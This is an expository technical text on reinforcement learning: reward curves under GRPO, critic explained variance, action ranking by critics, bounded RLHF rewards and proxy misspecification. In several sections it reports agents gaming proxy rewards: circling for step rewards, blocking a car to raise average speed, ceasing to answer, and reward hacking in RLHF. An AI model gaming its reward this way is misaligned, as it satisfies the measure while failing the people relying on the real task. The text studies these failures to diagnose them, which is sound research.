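
Reward curves can also differ when success rates are the same. Suppose a language model answers 20% of questions correctly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.20. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the average to 2.0, while adding 0.5 to every reward instead raises it to 0.70. Adding a format bonus of 0.1 only to wrong answers with the right layout raises it to 0.28 if all the wrong answers qualify.

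GRPO normalises the scores within each group, so the change of scale and the constant offset have no effect on learning. Four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have the same advantages as four with scores of 10.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Two runs could therefore make identical updates and end with identical policies, even though one reward curve lies far above the other.

A format bonus changes the updates because it scores wrong answers with the right layout above other wrong answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared two models trained on mathematics problems, one rewarded only for format and the other for correctness. Their benchmark results were nearly the same for about the first 15 steps, probably because both were mostly learning how to lay out a solution. The model rewarded for format then barely improved, even after 100 steps. Similar early results from two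 runs are therefore weak evidence that their rewards train the same skills.

### A search agent with three rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required the model to link two to four facts. They used GRPO with five attempts per question, each limited to ten turns or 8,192 tokens. They ran the training nine times, using each of three rewards with three random seeds, and kept the other settings the same.

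The exact-match reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. The overlap reward, known as token-F1, gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The third reward adds a floor, so a properly formatted answer with no overlap gets 0.1. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", the rewards are as follows.

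| Attempt | Exact match | Overlap | Overlap with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marie Sklodowska Curie | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Irène Joliot Curie (her daughter) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Albert Einstein | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No answer before the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the model matched the reference in 4.5% to 4.8% of attempts under all three rewards. Its average reward was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with overlap and 0.113 with the floor, a 2.5-fold difference. An exact match earns 1 under every reward, so nearly all of this difference came from the other attempts, which averaged 0, about 0.03 and about 0.07 respectively.

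The three longest runs used seed 44 and lasted about 310 steps. The run with the floor had the highest peak reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak exact-match rate, 20.5%. The run with overlap alone peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%, and the exact-match run peaked at 0.216 and 21.6%. These exact-match rates are too close to rank, but someone who looked only at the reward curves would have put the run with the floor far ahead of the exact-match run.

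Jayadas and colleagues then tested saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, on 51,713 questions from seven collections. Six of the collections played no part in training. The untrained model averaged 0.092 on exact match. The best checkpoints from the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed, had these scores:

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
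|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Overlap with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Training with the exact-match reward gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed, even though that reward depends only on exact match. It also gave the lowest scores on word overlap and on a more lenient test that accepts any answer containing the reference.

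Much of the deficit seems to come from attempts that never produced an answer. On the four collections that require several linked facts, models trained on exact match gave no usable answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% with overlap and 5.0% with the floor. When models finished after two searches, the most successful number for all of them, those trained on exact match were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% with overlap and 34.1% with the floor. This comparison somewhat favors a model that fails to answer the hardest questions, because the questions it does answer are easier, but it suggests that the exact-match models were not worse at choosing answers.

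### When every attempt gets the same reward

Jayadas and colleagues propose that the exact-match reward often gave GRPO nothing to learn from. If all five attempts are wrong, each earns 0, which is also the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient.

With an overlap reward, the same five wrong answers can still produce an update. Suppose they earn 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the advantages are +1.75, +0.50, and −0.75 for the other three. GRPO makes "Marie Sklodowska Curie" more likely, which is useful, but it also makes her daughter's name somewhat more likely.

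The floor also gives wrong answers a higher reward than missing ones. If three attempts give unrelated answers and two run out of tokens, the other two rewards are 0 for all five attempts. With the floor, the finished attempts have an advantage of +0.82 and the unfinished ones −1.22. A floor of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Even a small bonus can push a model strongly towards finishing its answers, which fits the low rate of missing answers in those runs.

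If every attempt has the same chance p of earning 1, independently of the others, the probability that a group of G attempts all get the same binary reward is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For five attempts per question and a success rate of 4.6%, the formula gives 79% as the share of groups with identical rewards. The true share is probably higher because questions differ in difficulty. For example, if a model always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula then gives 6% for five attempts, although every group has identical rewards.

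*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all attempts at a problem received the same reward while a 9-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics with four attempts per problem. Of 800 groups of attempts logged in one run, 69% had identical rewards (55% were all wrong and 14% all right). If the model had a 25% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, roughly the untrained model's accuracy, 32% of groups would have had identical rewards.

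They also kept the binary reward and changed only the advantage, setting it to +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the group's other answers. Average test accuracy over seven seeds was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the usual advantage and 25.5% before training. This model could learn from a binary reward once groups with identical rewards also produced updates. This is good evidence that the lack of updates from such groups can matter a great deal, though it comes from a different model and task.

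The evidence from the search agent itself is indirect. Jayadas and colleagues did not log how much rewards varied within groups, so nobody can check how many groups gave no gradient. But exact match produced the smallest gradients of the three rewards with every seed. With two of the three seeds, the exact-match model's choices also stayed about as random throughout training as they were at the start. Other differences between the rewards could have caused both results.

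A larger group might have solved the problem without a denser reward. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size to eight, accuracy with the usual advantage rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. Larger groups should help less when success is very rare. At a success rate of 25%, going from four attempts to eight cuts the expected share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward from 32% to 10%. At 4.6%, going from five to ten cuts it only from 79% to 62%.

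### How strong is the evidence against exact match?

With only three seeds, exact match could have come last every time by chance. If the reward made no difference, the probability of that would be (1/3)³, or 3.7%, and the probability that some reward, not necessarily exact match, would come last every time would be 11%. The 11% figure is safer for a reader who had no prior reason to suspect exact match, and it is not strong evidence that the reward made a difference.

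The result also depends on when the comparison stops. After 180 steps, the models had seen little more than half of the training questions, and several were still improving. With seed 44, the exact-match model's best score rose from 0.249 in the first 180 steps to 0.318 by step 310, higher than the 0.309 of the model with the floor. Exact match may simply start slowly, which would make sense if most groups give no gradient until the model begins to succeed.

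Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint on the same questions they used to report its score. Each score is the best of about 18 to 31 test results, and picking the best of many noisy results makes the score too high. If a model's ability stayed constant and its results varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 18 would overstate that ability by about 1.8 points. The overlap reward's lead over exact match was 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points with the three seeds, so only the last is clearly larger than such an error.

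Larger models have given the opposite result. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter agents scored an average of 0.422 when trained with the exact-match reward and 0.391 with the overlap reward. The agent trained on overlap had gradually stopped answering, though its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. A missing answer received the same 0 as a wrong one, so the reward did not directly discourage this. When the researchers subtracted 0.1 for not searching and 0.1 for not answering, the overlap reward's score rose to 0.429, slightly above exact match.

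These results do not show that partial credit is better or worse in general. PPO can learn from a set of answers that are all wrong if its critic predicted a different reward, which may be part of why exact match did better in that experiment. In both experiments, though, the weaker reward left a model that often failed to answer. Logging the share of attempts that produced an answer would have shown this more directly than the reward curve.

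### What averaging can hide

Published curves usually average over training steps and random seeds as well as episodes. Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, trained simulated robot arms and plotted success on one task as a 21-step moving average. Such an average, taken over the current step and the previous 20, lags a steady climb by about ten steps. For another task, Wong plotted each seed's highest value over nine logged steps to filter out noise. On such a plot, a policy whose success alternated between 50% and 90% would appear as a flat line at 90%.

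Averaging over seeds can produce a value that doesn't match any single run. Wong ran ordinary PPO with 16 seeds on a task where the arm has to grasp and lift a cube, and measured task completion from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.43 but the median was 0.12. Only seven seeds got above 0.15, and the mean is about what seven nearly perfect runs and nine near-failures would give. A mean curve may also climb smoothly when individual seeds jump from failure to success at different times.

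In Wong's drawer-opening task, nearly equal averages hid a real difference between two training methods. Ordinary training averaged 0.700, and a method that restarts some episodes near the step where the agent is struggling averaged 0.703. The new method raised the median from 0.73 to 0.81, but its worst run scored 0.11, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training, so most users would get a better robot but an unlucky user would get a much worse one.

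Splits like this are common enough to check for. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that on its hardest task about 40% of runs ended near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, though it used only ten seeds. The mean of those two groups is 0.52, which hardly any run would get. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which most agents get a return of about −450 and some get −250, with a mean of about −425. If those were the only two outcomes, one agent in eight would get −250.

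Using too few seeds can also make a difference appear where there is none. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Plotting every seed as a thin line, as Wong does, lets a reader see both problems.

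### Training episodes and test episodes

During training, an agent usually takes some random actions to explore. Researchers often turn these off for testing, which can raise or lower the success rate. Random actions can spoil a good route, but they can also free an agent from a loop that would otherwise last until time ran out.

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents to reach any chosen square on an 8×8 grid, using 20 seeds and random exploration. The test had no random moves and covered every pair of start and goal. Two seeds had similar success late in training, 49% and 51%, but scored 26% and 65% on the test. Another seed's success fell from 68% late in training to 53% on the test, and one rose from 31% to 59%. Averaged over all 20 seeds, late training success and test success were both 44%, so the mean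 curve did not show these differences. Exploration may not explain all of them, since the training figures also depend on which starts and goals came up and on how the policy was changing at the time.

The starting position of episodes also affects the score. Wong's new method started some drawer-opening episodes near a difficult step, and the arm scored 0.92 on those episodes but 0.74 on episodes from the normal starting position. About 30% of episodes started near the difficult step, so averaging all episodes together would have given about 0.79. Wong therefore counted only episodes from the normal start.

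Language models have similar problems. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training them on small budgets, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its untrained version by 16.7 points when both answered directly, but scored 23.6 points lower when both could reason at length first. Small tests also add noise. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

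The two curves may also move at different times. In Verma's runs, the training score trailed accuracy on separate test questions by roughly 50 to 100 steps. A flat training curve could therefore mean that the model was already improving, or that the rewards within each group were identical. Logging the share of such groups helps distinguish the two cases.

### When the ranking survives a change of reward

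Changing the reward does not always change which system performs best. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models, which are learned simulators that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. It trained a robot policy with GRPO inside each simulator for every combination of two tasks and three rewards (42 runs), then measured the policies' success in a conventional physics simulator.

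One reward came from a network trained to score camera images. Another came from a general vision-language model that watched the sequence of images, and the third measured how closely the predicted image resembled one of the finished task. For pressing a bell, the success rates in percent were:

| World model | Trained scorer | Vision-language model | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | 75 | 69 | 72 |
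| Ctrl-World | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| RoboScape | 69 | 55 | 63 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 67 | 54 | 63 |
| OpenSora | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| IRASim | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| iVideoGPT | 53 | 48 | 52 |

WoVR ranked first among the simulators for the bell task and Ctrl-World ranked first for adjusting a bottle, whichever reward was used. With both tasks combined, the rank correlations between pairs of rewards ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. Calculated for each task from the published success rates, the correlations are 0.93 to 0.96 for the bell and 0.64 to 0.79 for the bottle, where several simulators were within a few points of each other.

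This is evidence against the idea that changing the reward changes the result of every comparison. It is consistent with the near-zero correlations that Booth and colleagues found, because they ranked rewards under different algorithms, whereas Jin and colleagues ranked simulators under different rewards. The choice of reward still affected the robot's performance. With Cosmos-Predict-2.5, its success rate at pressing the bell varied by 13 points across rewards.

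The starting policies may also have made these tasks less sensitive to the reward, because they succeeded 44% of the time with the bell and 55% with the bottle. At either rate, with groups of four and a binary reward, the formula above gives identical rewards in only about 13% of groups, compared with 79% for the search agent early in training. These three rewards could also take intermediate values, which makes exact ties even rarer.

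Jin and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed and reported results for the best checkpoint on the same episodes they used to choose it. The leading simulators stayed ahead often enough that chance alone probably doesn't explain their lead, but the order of the others is less certain. The comparison also uses success rates measured after training, so it doesn't show whether ranking the seven simulators by their reward curves would give the same order.

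## What does critic error say about task success?

Training logs usually show the critic's error next to the reward curve. A low error means the critic can predict how much proxy reward the current policy will collect. The policy may still fail at the task. The critic may also fail to distinguish the better of two actions, which PPO partly relies on it to do.

### Critic loss and explained variance

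Take a batch of N visited states. Let Gᵢ be the return that the agent collected from state sᵢ onwards, and V(sᵢ) the critic's prediction. The critic loss is the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ ( V(sᵢ) − Gᵢ )²

Explained variance compares the spread of the errors with the spread of the returns:

EV = 1 − Var( G − V(s) ) / Var( G )

A critic that predicts every return exactly has an explained variance of 1. One that predicts the average return in every state scores 0, and one whose errors vary more than the returns do scores below 0.

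If the designer multiplies every reward by c, the returns are also multiplied by c. A critic whose predictions scale the same way makes errors c times as large, so its loss is c² times as large. Suppose the critic for the key-and-door task is typically off by 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.04. With rewards ten times as large, an equally good critic has a loss of 4. Raw losses from runs with different rewards are therefore not comparable. Explained variance is unaffected by this scaling because both variances in its formula are multiplied by c², which cancels.

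Explained variance also ignores any constant error. A critic that is exactly 5 too high in every state has a loss of 25 and an explained variance of 1.

### The error that no critic can remove

Even a perfect critic usually has a loss above zero, because two episodes from the same state can end differently. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, there is no discounting, and the agent succeeds with probability p from the start state. The best prediction there is p. It misses by 1 − p when the agent succeeds and by p when it fails, so the mean squared error is

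p (1 − p)² + (1 − p) p² = p (1 − p)

The lowest possible loss at the start state is 0.09 whether the success rate is 10% or 90%. As an agent's success rate improves from 0% to 50%, this minimum rises from 0 to 0.25, so a rising critic loss can be a sign of progress.

Explained variance has a similar limit. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, treat each return as the true value of the state plus noise from whatever happens later. Let P_B be the variance of the true values across states, P_A the variance of the critic's errors about those values, and R the average variance of the noise. The returns then have variance P_B + R, the differences between returns and predictions have variance P_A + R, and

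EV = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

A perfect critic has P_A = 0, but its explained variance is below 1 if there is any noise. If an agent spends half its time in states from which it succeeds 90% of the time and half in states from which it succeeds 10% of the time, then P_B is 0.16, R is 0.09, and a perfect critic has an explained variance of 0.64. If the chance of success is 50% in every state, the values do not differ and a perfect critic has an explained variance of 0.

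The sign of the critic's explained variance is more informative than its size. If it is positive, subtracting the critic's prediction from the return leaves less noise in the advantages than subtracting the batch average, which is roughly what GRPO does. If it is zero or negative, the critic is no better than the batch average at reducing noise.

The returns that the critic has to predict also change when the policy changes, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) stresses. A jump in the critic's loss may therefore mean that the agent has just learned something and the critic has not caught up.

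### A perfect critic of the wrong reward

Explained variance can be perfect when the success rate is 0%. If the agent that earned 0.02 for every forward step walks in circles until time runs out, its return depends only on how much time is left. A critic whose input includes a clock can predict that return exactly, which gives an explained variance of 1. If an agent reaches the goal half the time under the sparse reward, its critic has a lower explained variance because the returns are harder to predict.

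The guarantees that Su and colleagues prove for PPO do not rule this out, since they concern only the reward that the designer supplied.

### Bellman error and value error

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A critic's Bellman error in a given state is the amount by which it violates this equation, and it equals the average one-step surprise δ in that state. Value error is the distance between the critic's prediction and the true value.

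Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a small Bellman error is weak evidence of a small value error, because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a critic that is 10 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. A critic that is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along the agent's path has a value error one-tenth as large, but its Bellman error is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, about twenty times larger.

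The problem is worse with limited data. Suppose the records include a step from state A to state B but no step out of B. The critic can give B any value and then set A's value to match. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that infinitely many wrong solutions can fit a finite set of data exactly.

In many PPO programs, the logged critic loss is measured against the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage, rather than the plain return. With λ = 1, this target equals the observed return. With λ = 0, it is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, so the loss mostly measures how consistent the critic's predictions are with each other. Lowering λ can therefore reduce the logged loss without bringing the predictions any closer to the true values.

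Value error also doesn't measure whether a critic orders states correctly. The critic that is 10 too high everywhere still puts any two states in the right order, while the one with alternating errors may not.

### Ranking two actions in the same state

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to identify which action is better in a given state. But most of the variation in returns comes from some states being much better than others. On the key-and-door grid with the sparse reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from near 0 to 1. An agent thirty steps from the goal has a value of 0.740. If it wastes two steps by turning away and back, its value drops by only 0.015, to 0.725.

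Suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Leaving out the noise in the returns, the variance of the values is 100²/12, or 833, and the variance of the errors is 4. Explained variance is

1 − 4/833 = 0.995

Now let two actions lead to states whose values differ by 0.5. The difference between the two predictions has an error with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The critic picks the better action when this error does not outweigh the true difference, which happens with probability

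Φ(0.5 / 2.83) = Φ(0.177) = 0.57

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin would be right 50% of the time. To reach 96%, the critic would need errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an explained variance of 0.99995. A log that shows two decimals would print 1.00 for both critics.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because a network often makes similar errors in similar states. If the errors in the two states had a correlation of 0.99, the same critic would pick the better action 96% of the time, and its explained variance would still be 0.995. A critic with this explained variance can therefore rank actions almost perfectly or be nearly useless for ranking them, and only a direct test of the rankings can show which is true.

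The harm from a bad ranking depends on λ. When λ is below 1, the advantage includes predictions for later states, which differ between actions. At λ = 1, the only prediction left is V(s), which is the same for every action in that state. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action adds no bias and can greatly reduce noise. In Su and colleagues' analysis, the term that carries critic error into the policy update disappears at λ = 1, but their proof assumes the critic can represent the true values exactly, which a real network may not be able to do.

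### A trading game with a known best policy

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested PPO in a game where they knew the reward was correct. A simulated broker takes orders from an informed trader, who has a signal about where the price is heading, and from uninformed clients, whose orders arrive at random. The broker chooses a speed between −100 and 100 at which to trade in the open market. Fast trading is expensive, but slow trading leaves the broker holding inventory that may lose value. Cartea, Jaimungal and Sánchez-Betancourt had already solved this game mathematically, so Wong and Campajola could compute the best action in every state.

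They divided each episode into 5,000 steps and derived a reward for each step from the broker's overall payoff. They checked the algebra numerically and also confirmed that dividing time into steps barely changes the best policy. Here the proxy reward and the true metric agree in expectation, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

PPO came fairly close to the best policy when there were no uninformed clients, with a typical error of 5.5 in trading speed. It failed when client orders were random, even though the critic's explained variance was 0.93. Over five seeds, its average payoff was −5.75, compared with 0.13 for the best policy, and its typical error in trading speed was about 20.

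Wong and Campajola then tested how well the critics ranked actions. In each of 120 states, they compared two actions, one 10 units faster than the policy's chosen speed and one 10 units slower. They simulated the rest of the episode 32 times for each action, using the same random market movements for both, to find out which was better. The critic's choice was the action with the higher sum of immediate reward and predicted value of the next state. It was right in 51.7% of the tests. In the 71 states where the simulations gave a clear winner, it was right in 49.3%. The predicted and simulated differences between the two actions had a correlation of 0.22, or 0.05 when calculated from ranks.

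With 120 tests, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so these critics might be slightly better than a coin flip, like the critic in the worked example. The game makes the task hard because a difference of 20 in speed for a single step changes the broker's inventory by only 0.004 units, which is tiny compared with the differences between states. PPO also depended heavily on the critic here. Training used γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away entered the advantage directly with a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps away with less than 0.01.

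Wong and Campajola also changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training setup | Payoff | Typical error in speed | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified reward | −5.75 ± 4.82 | 19.8 | 0.93 |
| Without a small correction for step length | −4.27 ± 5.59 | 18.0 | 0.79 |
| Without the price as an input | −6.84 ± 7.79 | 19.1 | 0.84 |
| Verified reward × 100 | −34.99 ± 0.78 | 31.0 | 0.42 |

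In the first three rows, explained variance ranges from 0.79 to 0.93 with no reliable difference in payoff. Multiplying the rewards by 100 lowered the payoff with every seed, by an average of 29 in the original units. This scaling doesn't change the best policy, and a critic whose predictions were also multiplied by 100 would have kept its explained variance of 0.93, but the trained critic reached only 0.42. One plausible reason is that Adam, which adjusted the network weights, takes steps of roughly the same size however large the error is, so the predictions had to change about 100 times as much at about the same speed. The drop in explained variance was a useful warning here, although the earlier 0.93 had not been a sign of success.

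PPO may also have failed because its network was too simple to represent the best policy. To test this, Wong and Campajola trained networks of the same design to copy the best action directly, and the ordinary feedforward network then controlled the broker with a typical error of 2.1. However, they ran this test in the version without uninformed clients, and PPO failed in the version with them. The best action in that harder version is still a fairly simple formula with one more input, so the network could probably represent it, but the test does not establish that.

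Next they tried potential-based shaping, using the true value under the best policy as the potential. This gives immediate feedback, because the expected shaped reward falls with the squared distance from the best action. The payoff rose by 1.57 on average, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and three of the five seeds improved. The result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and a gain of 6, which would have closed the whole gap.

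Wong and Campajola call weak action ranking a plausible cause of the failure, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The runs that worked also explored far more widely at the start, with a standard deviation of about 20 in trading speed compared with 1. Each policy trained on only 800 episodes.

Two further experiments show how much the known solution helped. With the informed trader's inventory and signal hidden, a controller that estimated both from past trades still earned 0.1297, while PPO averaged below −21. After trading costs were halved, PPO adjusted the old best policy and improved it in all five seeds, but closed only 2.2% of the gap to the new best policy.

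### Bounded rewards and a stable critic

Large rewards may also disrupt critics when developers train language models on human feedback. The proxy there is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores have no upper limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that very high scores increase the variance of returns, which makes the critic's regression harder. The advantages then become unstable and the policy updates too aggressive.

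Their remedy compares an answer's score r with the score r_ref of an answer by the model as it was before this training:

r_RL = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. The reward rises fastest near that point and then levels off. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, a lead of 6 gives 0.998, and a lead of 10 adds almost nothing more.

Fu and colleagues support the argument with a proof that if every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler and stronger argument is that the model receives this reward only once, at the end of an answer, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

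They first trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B using PPO on about 33,000 examples. They compared their method with the raw reward and seven other remedies, and had another language model judge the answers against those of the starting model. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with their reward and 0.1% with the raw one. Rescaling the rewards using the lowest and highest values seen so far gave 67.0%.

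Keeping rewards small was not enough by itself. One remedy standardised the scores using their running average and spread, and another cut off scores more than one standard deviation from the average, but both had win rates of almost zero. Neither method sets a fixed ceiling on the original score, because the running average can rise with the scores.

The second round of experiments covered four base models and several algorithms. With the raw reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under both PPO and A2C, which use critics. The bounded reward prevented these collapses. Under GRPO, which has no critic, no model collapsed, and bounding made less difference. This pattern fits the argument about critics, but bounding also helped under GRPO with Llama3.1-8B, where the win rate ended near 0.62, versus 0.52 with the raw reward. GRPO already rescales rewards within each group, so this benefit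 probably came from the bounded reward levelling off at high scores, where the reward model is less reliable.

With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did no visible harm, and under GRPO it ended slightly ahead of the bounded reward, 0.84 to 0.81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that bounding has little effect on a run's best checkpoint. Bounding mainly helps the model stay good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

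### Does a better critic give a better policy?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas and colleagues compared the usual critic with a much more accurate one, fitted to 5 million state-action pairs from the current policy. The usual critic did not predict the true values well. It reduced the noise in policy updates compared with having no critic, but by far less than the accurate one did. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023), Marchesini and Amato improved the critic's fit by testing slightly altered copies of it, and obtained policies with higher returns on standard control tasks.

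Pan and colleagues added random noise to the predictions of a trained critic for FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid of ice. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed when the critic's explained variance was far below zero. They then built an algorithm that uses the critic when explained variance is above zero and the group average otherwise. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the algorithm reached a success rate of 60%, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics problems, the rates were 42%, 37% and 38% respectively. These are the best results from each run, so all of them are probably somewhat high. A better critic could improve task success here because the reward in these tasks closely follows success.

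For language models that reason step by step, the true value of a partial answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this chance at nine points in each answer by having the model complete the answer 128 times from each point, then checked whether the critic predicted the rise or fall between neighbouring points. A standard PPO critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. When the model wrongly stated in one answer that an equation had a single solution, its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic predicted a slight rise.

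The alternative critic produces a number for each token, adds these up along the answer, and converts the total into a probability. With the policy held fixed, it correctly identified whether the value rose or fell 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard critic. Although this gain is small, average scores on mathematics tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. A small advantage may add up over thousands of tokens. The new critic also estimated the values themselves more accurately, so better tracking of these changes may explain only part of the improvement.

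Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, ran a test closer to the one in the trading game. In text-based household and online shopping tasks, they sampled several actions from the same point, played each one out repeatedly, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The PPO critic ranked actions better than chance near the end of a task, but was close to guessing far from the end. Explained variance also fell with distance from the end, so in these tasks a low value was some indication that the critic ranked actions poorly.

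Liu and colleagues then added a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. The algorithm gives credit to an action when this probability rises, and reduces the credit when the predictions have been unreliable. Success rates were up to 4.1 percentage points higher than those of the best competing method. The error of this second output relates directly to the task, but it measures how predictable success is, so an agent that always fails can have an error of zero.

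Changing the reward used to train a robot planner's value module can leave task success almost unchanged. In *World-Value-Action Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates several possible future videos of a task, scores them with a value module and uses the best ones to choose its actions. They first trained the value module on a dense reward with nine kinds of terms, then retrained only that module on a sparse reward for success alone. Average success on a set of simulated tasks was 98.1% with the dense reward and 98.4% with the sparse one.

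The value module had little room to affect the result, because the robot had learned its actions from expert demonstrations and succeeded 96.4% of the time without planning. Picking an imagined future at random gave 96.7%. A PPO agent trained from scratch has no demonstrations to learn from, so errors in its critic can reduce task success much more.

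## When does further optimisation of a proxy lower true performance?

Early in training, changes that raise the proxy often raise the true metric too. For example, the key-and-door agent earns 0.02 for every forward step. Before training, it wastes many steps turning on the spot, so learning to move forward increases its reward and may also help it reach the goal more often. If it then learns to walk in circles, its reward keeps rising but its success rate falls.

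Researchers often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A log of the proxy return doesn't reveal the fall in true performance, because the proxy return keeps rising. Even a true metric can miss part of the damage, because overall success can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common. With some proxies, however, the true return keeps rising until training ends.

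### Nine flawed rewards

In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reported one of the first systematic searches for this pattern. Its four simulated tasks were controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a COVID-19 epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxies for them, each with one of three faults.

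| Fault | Example from the traffic task | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

One study of nine proxy rewards trained agents with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually collected more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they collected less true reward, and in four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

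One of the sudden drops in true performance came from rewarding average speed where a side road joins a motorway. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others a little. Large networks stopped it on the side road. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the car merges and everyone slows to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays stopped and the other 19 cars drive at 20, the average across all 20 cars is 19, so the reward is higher even though one car never reaches its destination.

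In the epidemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but meant that strict rules applied when the public saw little sign of illness. In the diabetes task, the proxy measured health risk and the true metric was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall.

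Other kinds of capability besides network size also affected the true reward. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infection, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

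In most cases the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across 30 episodes, even for trained agents that did badly on the true metric. The correlation was negative only when average speed was the proxy for commute time at the junction. A designer therefore can't infer that a proxy is safe from its positive correlation with the true reward.

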